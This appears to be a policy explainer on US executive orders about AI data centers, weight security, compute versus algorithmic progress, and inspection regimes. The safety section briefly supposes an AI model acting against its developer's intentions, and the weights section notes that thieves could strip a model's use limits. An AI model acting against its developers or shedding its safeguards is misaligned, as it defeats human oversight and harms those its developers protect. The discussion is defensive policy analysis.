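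Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that would outperform the best human minds in almost every field. But Trump gave his term, "Super Intelligence," the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, including an email spam filter.

The change could have legal consequences later. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition and changes to existing laws that refer to AI. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, some systems could fall outside laws that now cover them, while a broader definition could extend those laws to more systems. Meanwhile, companies have to work with two sets of terms, because California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep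 using "artificial intelligence".

Federal agencies have mostly complied, though not consistently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the Energy Department had announced research awards for "Super Intelligence", but half of the 12 listed projects still had "AI" in their descriptions. Trump has called people who keep using the old term "the enemy". In early December, he also said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

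By then, the Justice Department had set up another task force, this one to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The task force gives prosecutors a clearer role when someone misuses AI, but it does not require developers to test models before release.

In the same week as Trump's remark, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and called on Congress to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. His declaration has no legal effect, because only a president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act.

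## Whether faster data center construction makes AI less safe

Faster construction affects safety less directly than removing rules on AI, which changes what developers have to do. Its effect depends on what companies train in the new data centers, how well they protect it and who can check. Saving a few months on one data center probably does little to bring dangerous AI closer, because better algorithms have recently contributed more to AI progress than bigger training runs. Biden wanted companies that leased federal land for data centers to meet security standards and cooperate with government testing of their models. Trump dropped both conditions in his order to speed up construction, which is a clearer loss for safety.

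AI safety risks here are risks from AI models themselves, such as theft, misuse, or a model acting against its developer's intentions. They are separate from turbine exhaust and reactor accidents, which can harm people regardless of what the data center computes.

### How construction could affect the risk

Developers use computing power, or compute, to train models, run them and test new ideas. If a large data center opens six months early, its owner may be able to train a more capable model that much sooner, but work on safeguards does not automatically speed up. If the new model is good at breaking into computer systems, hospitals and banks have six months less to fix their software. Safety researchers also need compute, so a larger supply could help them, but only if companies share it with them.

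Building quickly could also leave a data center poorly protected. The most valuable thing in an AI data center is often a set of model weights, the numbers set during training that determine a model's answers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove the limits its developer put on its use. Security is easier to design into a new site than to add later, and a company in a hurry may accept poorly vetted equipment or contractors. This is an inference from how people build things, not from a known theft at a rushed site.

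A longer American lead could also leave time for caution, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argued. Faster construction improves safety in this way only if it lengthens the lead, rivals don't speed up in response, and the leader spends the extra time on safety. The last condition looks doubtful because Trump shortened the government's voluntary review of advanced models to protect the lead.

Building data centers in the United States may also make AI easier to supervise. In the AGORA text of Order 14141, Biden argued that domestic construction would help keep adversaries from accessing powerful future systems. American officials and courts also have authority over a data center in Ohio that they would not have over one abroad. This advantage depends on location and is the same whether the site opens in 2028 or 2029, so speed matters here only if delays at home would push a project overseas.

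### Biden's conditions for federal sites

In section 4 of Executive Order 14141 (Federal Register, 2025), Biden told the secretaries of defense and energy to include safety conditions in their leases for AI data centers. Companies would have to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, covering model weights as well as buildings and equipment. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and its AI Safety Institute would choose the standards.

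Companies would also have to sign an agreement with the institute to help it study and evaluate their models for national security and other significant risks, and they would take part in regular government assessments of models developed at the sites. They would have to report their investors, and the secretaries could tell them to limit the involvement of particular investors on national security grounds. Biden gave the defense secretary a year to issue regulations, with penalties, to protect computing hardware at military sites, and told the energy secretary to impose essentially the same rules.

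Each bidder for a site also had to submit a plan for protecting it, including rules on access for staff and materials, and the secretaries had to consider the plan when they chose the winners.

The testing agreement covered any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the federal site, even if the company had trained it in a private data center. If a company wanted to use the site for its main product, the agreement could have covered its most advanced model.

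Biden let the secretaries leave out a condition if they judged it inconsistent with national security or the public interest. The institute could evaluate a model, but the order gave it no power to delay or block the model's release. The order also covered few sites. Biden asked each of the two secretaries to find at least three if possible, and most developers build on private land.

### What Trump's order left out

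In section 9 of Order 14318, Trump told the interior and energy secretaries to offer sites on federal land after consulting industry, but set no conditions about protecting model weights or testing models. He made military leases "subject to security and force protection considerations", but force protection means keeping troops and bases safe, not stopping someone from copying a model.

| Subject | Order 14141 (Biden) | Order 14318 (Trump) |
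|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Leases require technical standards | No requirement |
| Testing models for national security risks | Companies sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No requirement |
| Investors | Companies report them, and officials can limit their involvement | No requirement |
| Computing hardware | Regulations with penalties on military land, and similar rules on Energy Department land | No requirement |
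| Construction dates | Begin by 1 January 2026, full operation by the end of 2027 | No target |

Trump left departments free to write security terms into their own leases. The Energy Department asked for bids at four sites between 9 September and 31 October 2025, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. By the following summer the sites were at different stages, and little information about the terms is public.

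The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), for Oak Ridge in Tennessee, cites Trump's order and includes a draft lease. But by August 2026 the department was not accepting the proposals it had requested and had turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. At Savannah River in South Carolina, NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, planned to judge bids on technological readiness, finances and permitting plans. In July 2026 it chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease in phases, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

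The Paducah site in Kentucky was further along. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) names the investment company Brookfield as developer of a 1.8-gigawatt campus, part of a private investment of more than $100 billion. The press release covers jobs, electricity bills and new gas plants, but mentions no conditions on model weights or testing. The lease may still include such conditions, since a press release may not list all of a lease's terms. But people outside the deal cannot count on them, as they could have if the president had required them in a published order.

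In June 2026, Trump partly replaced the testing condition in Biden's leases with his own program for advanced models. The program is broader because it can cover a model trained anywhere, but it is voluntary. A company that refused Biden's agreement would have risked losing the site.

### Whether speed required dropping the conditions

Along with conditions, Biden set deadlines for officials to ask for bids by 31 March 2025 and announce the winners by 30 June. The Energy Department started asking for bids more than five months after the first deadline and announced Brookfield's selection almost thirteen months after the second. It expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, whereas Biden wanted sites running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

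The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trump. Biden's dates were untested goals and may have been unrealistic. The Paducah project is also very large and includes 2 gigawatts of new gas generation. But Trump's officials were in charge when the first deadlines passed, and Order 14141 was still in force. There is no sign in the record that removing the security conditions made federal sites available sooner.

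Other parts of Biden's order were more likely to cause delay. He wanted developers to obtain enough new clean power to match a data center's use hour by hour, which might have taken years in some places. Trump could have removed that condition and kept the ones on security and testing. Signing a testing agreement takes much less time than building a power plant, and a company can cooperate with evaluators while construction continues.

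Strict security can take time, because a company may have to vet its staff, replace suppliers and redesign its network. If federal land comes with too many demands, the company can build on private land instead. These are good reasons to choose the standards carefully and help companies meet them, but weaker reasons to have no standard for a site that may hold one of the world's most capable models.

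### Protecting model weights at new sites

Some protections depend on decisions that engineers make early. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. A thief who controlled a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them out in a little over two hours. If the hardware limited outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take more than nine days, giving the company much longer to notice. This limit might suit a site used only for training, but a busy site serving customers would need more capacity.

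In 2024, researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, described five levels of security for model weights. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable governments. Companies cannot reach the highest level just by buying better locks and software, because a foreign intelligence service can recruit employees or tamper with equipment before it arrives.

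The Trump administration's AI Action Plan addresses part of this problem. It recommends that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and NIST work with industry to write new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. But the plan proposes these centers for military and intelligence work, so a commercial developer that trains a model in an ordinary data center would not have to meet the standards, even if the military later used that model.

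Protecting one site is also not enough if a company keeps copies of its model's weights at ten sites. A thief will look for the least protected copy, so a federal lease could secure a model only if its terms covered every other company data center that holds the weights. Biden's wording partly did this by covering property used "in the course of work performed on the site", but it's unclear how broadly officials would have applied it.

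The government can most easily get security commitments before it gives a developer something the developer wants. In Order 14141, Biden offered land and priority in federal permitting in exchange for security and testing. The government could attach similar terms to loans. It would have more trouble attaching them to a wetland permit on private land, because a permit's conditions generally have to relate to the purposes of the law that requires the permit. Congress would probably have to pass a law allowing that.

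### How much compute drives AI progress

The argument that faster construction brings AI's dangers sooner depends on how much AI progress comes from new data centers. Some of the best evidence comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means better methods for training or running models, which get more ability out of the same amount of computing.

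Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of those that advanced the state of the art. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company used, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press.

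A company could train such a model, which takes 10²⁶ operations, in 100 days with about 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts (MW) of power. This rough estimate assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A data center must add at least 100 MW to qualify under Trump's permitting order, more than twice what this training run needs. Companies would use sites that large for bigger runs, for many experiments at once, or to serve customers.

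Anthropic's test scores also show that models can improve without better results in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan uses the scores to illustrate the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. The scores are evidence against judging progress by pretraining alone, but they don't show that chips are unimportant, because reinforcement learning also uses compute.

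Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with what he wrote about algorithms, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which require chips. A company with twice as many chips can try more ideas, even if the model it releases needs only a small share of those chips.

The companies' budgets suggest they agree. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a study by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Some of this money pays for answering customers' questions, so spending growth overstates the growth in research.

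AI models now do some AI research themselves, which also takes compute. METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the estimate is hard for others to check.

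Many new algorithms help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If many methods work like this, some of the progress credited to algorithms depended on bigger data centers. Davidson thinks this only slightly weakens the case that AI could rapidly improve AI software without more hardware, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, at close to their current scale.

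### What a six-month delay would cost

A simple model can estimate the size of the effect. Suppose that each year a company's compute quadruples and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Its effective compute, which is compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, then grows twelvefold a year.

If all the company's new capacity arrived six months late, the company would have half the compute it had planned. At its normal rate of progress, it would need a little over three months to make up the difference. If only one site with a tenth of the planned total arrived late, the setback would be about two weeks.

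These growth rates are assumptions. The model also leaves out the effect of scarce chips on research, so it probably understates how much a long shortage would slow AI progress. Delaying one site would matter more if it were the only one large enough for a particular training run. Still, the estimate suggests that one faster permit has a small effect on when dangerous abilities arrive, while a national policy that speeds up most construction for several years could have a substantial one.

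### What would follow on each view

If compute is the main driver of AI progress, faster data center construction across the country also brings dangerous abilities closer. Officials would then have good reason to make the pace of building depend on progress in safeguards. Ordinary environmental permits would be a bad tool for this, since a wetland review, for example, delays data centers because of their location, regardless of how risky their AI is. Conditions on security and testing would address the danger more directly, without stopping construction.

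If AI progress comes mainly from better algorithms, faster permits and construction do little to hasten dangerous AI, but they also do little to keep the United States ahead of China. AI could still become dangerous in existing data centers. McCandlish expects AI to speed up its own improvement as it takes on more algorithmic research, even without much larger training runs. Safety would then depend mostly on what AI companies do internally, including how well people supervise the AI systems doing the research.

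Evidence from late 2026 supports the view that algorithms account for most of the recent gains in AI, and that a large supply of chips helps companies find those gains. If so, the total amount of construction matters over several years, but saving months on one project rarely does. Security matters whether chips or algorithms contribute more. If training is expensive, stealing a model's weights saves a thief billions of dollars. If algorithms are the scarcer asset, a thief also has reason to steal code and research notes, which could let a rival train a strong model with fewer chips.

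### Inspecting data centers

One safety argument for large domestic sites is that inspectors can find a building that draws hundreds of megawatts, count its chips and ask what its owner is training. The trend toward efficient training weakens this argument. By the same rough calculation as before, a company could complete 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at a site drawing about 4 MW, which would be much easier to hide.

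The day after Kaplan's article appeared, backslashN (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, raised this problem in *backslashN's Shortform*, arguing that low training compute was bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. If a model once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new methods were three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ to match it, and more to surpass it. The exchange was informal and relied partly on guesses about unpublished figures, but Nesov's point is sound. Inspection can still work for the largest models, though the size that inspectors need to watch for will keep falling.

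Laws that identify risky models by training compute have a similar problem. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point in California's safety law. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, and that McCandlish thinks capable models can fall below the higher threshold. Biden's order instead defined a frontier data center as one that could produce a model near the state of the art in either performance or compute, so the definition would have kept up as training became more efficient.

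Inspectors therefore need information about AI development as well as access to buildings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company to check such figures. A government could require the same access from every large developer in the country, including those using data centers that are already running.
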